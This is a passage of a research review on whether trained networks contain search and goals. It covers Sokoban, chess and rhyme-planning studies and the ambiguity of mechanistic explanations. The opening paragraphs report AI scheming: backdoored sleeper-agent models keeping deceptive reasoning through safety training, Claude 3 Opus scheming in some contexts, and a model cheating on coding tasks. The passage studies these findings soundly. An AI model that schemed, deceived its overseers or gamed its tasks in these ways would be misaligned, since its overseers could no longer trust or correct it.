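Developers can also create situations in which the motives lead to different behaviour, such as by credibly offering a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, but a schemer has a reason to refuse, because accepting might prevent its release. If the developers reject every model that accepts, they remove the reward-seekers and keep any competent schemers. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), warns that motives may also change after training, as models reflect on their goals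 or influence one another through shared memory. A prior over the results of training would not cover those changes.

Experiments have tested some of the premises, but not the bit counts. One premise is that training removes reasoning a model does not need. In the discussion of counting arguments, Hubinger cites the Sleeper Agents experiments, in which Hubinger's team trained models to misbehave in certain circumstances and then gave them safety training. The small models lost their deceptive reasoning, but the large ones kept it, and training them on adversarial examples made it more deceptive. A critic replied that the team had trained this reasoning in directly, and that training might affect deception differently if a model had derived it from some other goal. This seems right, so the result is better evidence about whether deceptive reasoning lasts than about whether training would produce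 it.

Other results cast doubt on the assumption that a model has a single goal, stored separately from everything else. According to the post on behavioural selection, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus rarely schemes, but has done so for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others. It may always have both values, with different situations bringing out each one. Anthropic researchers also produced a model that seeks to cheat on coding tasks but behaves well in conversation. The behaviour of Claude 3 Opus fits Carlsmith's doubts about the hydrogen-maximiser better than it fits selection for the simplest possible goal, because harmlessness is something developers train models for, not an arbitrary concept with a short description.

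## Looking for search inside trained networks

The simplicity arguments about scheming assume that a trained network contains a search procedure and a separate goal. Behaviour alone cannot show whether it does, so researchers have looked for plans inside networks. The best evidence comes from networks that play a puzzle game, play chess or write rhyming verse.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reuses its weights at every step, to play the game from reward alone. The network had no built-in rules or search procedure, yet it rivalled systems that did, and it solved more levels when given extra time before its first move. This suggests planning, but extra time might also help a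 network that relies on rules of thumb.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained a network of the same kind and searched its activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs) for two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. They used linear probes, which are small classifiers that take weighted sums of the activations. Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square, but it predicted the moves far better than similar probes that received the board instead. The predictions for all the squares together formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes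 became more accurate when the network had to stand still for five steps.

Activations can predict a move without causing it, so Bush and colleagues also changed them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations so that the network represented the short route as unused and the long one as planned. The change counted as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size with random probes:

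| Layer changed | Player takes long route | Same, random probes | Box takes long route | Same, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The represented routes therefore influence what the network does. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that such a plan predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

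In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network builds its plan. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. Many channels stand for a direction. For example, if a "box right" channel is active on a square, a box that reaches that square will move right. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

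The network applies the same small sets of weights at every square. Some start short pieces of route next to boxes and targets. Others extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, with a bias toward going straight. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along any route that runs into them and erase it. When two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. Multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

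Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. They locate its learned objective in the route channels, whose values are positive along routes that lead to targets and negative along routes that hit obstacles. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the channels do not record a route's length, so the learned objective differs from the reward. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because the shorter one connects first, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer one.

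Whether this meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on what counts as an explicitly represented objective. The network generates several routes and discards some of them, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't describe any component that scores complete routes and picks the best. Breadth-first search, a textbook method, also lacks one. It extends every route one square at a time and stops when one reaches the target, so it needs only a test for arrival. The network's target detectors seem to provide such a test.

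### Looking ahead in chess

The policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaGo's, can choose a move without a separate tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network itself looks ahead, using positions where it finds a single best line of play. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. Changing the activations on squares where later moves in the line would land had unusually large effects on the network's choice of current move. Some of its attention heads, which carry information between squares, passed information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

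*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, although this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles and concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead there, rather than the look-ahead itself failing. So even when a network contains a look-ahead procedure, that procedure may not decide the move.

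These experiments tested for representations of future moves but not of a goal. A network could represent the moves that usually follow in such positions without checking whether they lead to a win. Bush and colleagues similarly note that the 2024 chess study did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the earlier words changed as well as the rhyming word.

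In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) divide such planning into two parts. Forward planning creates an early representation of a later word, and backward planning uses it to choose the words in between. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activations at the end of the first line, then added this difference while a model read a new line. This changed the end of one model's second line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with only a billion parameters.

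Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reach a more cautious conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. The largest model they analysed in detail, with 14 billion parameters, plans over short distances. It continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it is about to write "accountant", and switching off the "accountant" feature and similar ones makes it choose "an" less often. In couplets, changing the rhyme features made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

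Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can find information that a model doesn't use. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, because those two models rely throughout on the word at the end of the first line.

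The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Changing the activations for the last word of the first line should change the rhyme in any model that rhymes, including one that doesn't use the rhyme until the last word of the second line. Maar and colleagues found stronger evidence when they removed the first line and the last word of the second. Models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made it likelier, though not necessarily by much. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring the planned word to influence every word leading up to it, so how many models count as planning depends partly on which standard we choose.

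A planned rhyme is a goal that lasts for one line at most. Hanna and Ameisen discuss tracing a model's behaviour back to a hidden goal only as a possible extension of their method.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In all these studies, researchers match a part of a network to a part of an algorithm, such as a channel to "push the box right". The usual test of a match is to swap values. Suppose that $v$ is a variable in algorithm $A$ and that $h$ is the part of network $N$ that supposedly stores it. We run both on an input $x$, but give $v$ and $h$ the values they would have had on another input $x'$. The match is perfect if, for every pair of inputs,

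$$N(x;\; h \leftarrow h(x')) = A(x;\; v \leftarrow v(x'))$$

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm can do this by checking for either "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

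The network is so small that Méloux and colleagues could test every part of it. They found 85 subnetworks that did the whole task perfectly on their own. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that passed the swapping test. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

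Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce them further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that worked.

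Some of these explanations may differ only in whether they include a spare neuron. These networks have far more capacity than their tasks need, while a network that plays Sokoban may have less to spare. But the number of spare neurons cannot explain why two different algorithms both matched perfectly. Choosing the explanation with the fewest parts did not solve the problem either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

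### Any algorithm in any network

So far, each variable has corresponded to particular neurons. A network could also spread a variable over a whole layer, so researchers often transform the layer's activations with a reversible map $\phi$, swap part of the result, and transform it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that does the task, under these further assumptions:

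- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.

Roughly, the proof works because each layer contains all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from that information and store it separately. After a swap, the map can produce activations that make the network give the same answer the algorithm would, so the map is doing the algorithm's computation.

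If a network stores its Sokoban moves in something like a table, an unrestricted map could still match it to a search. Another map could match a searching network to a table. Unrestricted maps would exclude only searches that need more sequential steps than the network has layers.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using small networks as $\phi$. One task was to complete sentences about two people. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the answer is "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The maps matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network does the task. On another task, comparing pairs of vectors for equality, the most complex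 maps passed more than 80% of swapping tests on an untrained network.

### What makes a map simple

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps and test them on new inputs, and the experiments partly support both suggestions. A language model with 410 million parameters began to learn the sentence task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, but linear maps, which can only take weighted sums, improved roughly as the model did. A complex map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not in its training data.

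The Sokoban results do well by both standards. It takes less than 7 bits to pick one of the network's 96 channels, whereas each of Bush and colleagues' probes has 160 weights. Yet directly changing the box channels redirected the network in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when using the probes. For the channels that record the player's movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The account of how routes grow also led to a correct prediction about a board 16 times the size of those in training.

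It is less clear why weighted sums should count as simple. One good reason is that a network's next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can read a linearly stored variable in one step. This justification comes from how the network works, unlike an observer's preference for Python or English. But a network can also use a variable that takes two layers to decode. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, although it reports no such case in a pretrained large language model. Some neuroscientists, who face the same question about brains, think linear maps allow too much, and others think they allow too little.

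Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps, but say they cannot formally justify this preference. Even linear maps sometimes passed more tests than the network's own accuracy would suggest, so they too may perform some of the computation attributed to the network. We could instead measure each map's description length and accept a longer map only if it fits much better. Researchers have tried this with probes, but have not agreed on how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy should justify. They would also have to choose a language for describing the maps. Testing maps on new inputs also requires choosing which kinds of input to use, since a map that works for new names may fail for new sentence patterns.

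Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may not matter if each one lets us predict and control the network. This is reasonable if the goal is to redirect a Sokoban-playing network, because we can use the route channels without deciding what to call the process that fills them, but it doesn't help us decide whether the network is an optimizer.

### Search or a bundle of rules

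We can describe the Sokoban network as a search that proposes routes from boxes and targets, rejects those that hit walls, and keeps one that connects a box to a target. We can also describe it as a set of learned rules applied at every square. These rules copy a planned rightward push from one square to the next square on the right, cancel a plan if there is a wall ahead, and keep the stronger of two competing directions.

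Both descriptions use the same channels and the same simple map, and if both are detailed enough to cover every weight, no experiment on the network can tell them apart. The search description is shorter in a language with a built-in instruction for searching a grid, while the rules are shorter in a language designed for patterns like the Game of Life, where each square responds only to its neighbours.

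Less detailed versions of the two descriptions lead to different predictions. Suppose every box has a short, open route to a target, but pushing one box along its route traps another. A search over whole plans should give up that route once it has had time to find the problem, even in layouts unlike those in training. Local rules should keep the route that connected first, however long the network waits, unless the network happened to learn a rule for that pattern in training.

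Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network changes which box it assigns to which target. These favour search, but they are a few selected cases. The length of a completed route makes no difference to the network, which looks more like local rules, although a breadth-first search for a single box would behave the same way. Better evidence would come from a large set of new levels that short routes fail to solve but longer routes can. If extra computation time made the network switch to the longer routes, and erasing the negative signals that cancel routes stopped it from switching, this would favour search. If it kept the short routes except in layouts close to its training levels, this would favour a bundle of rules.
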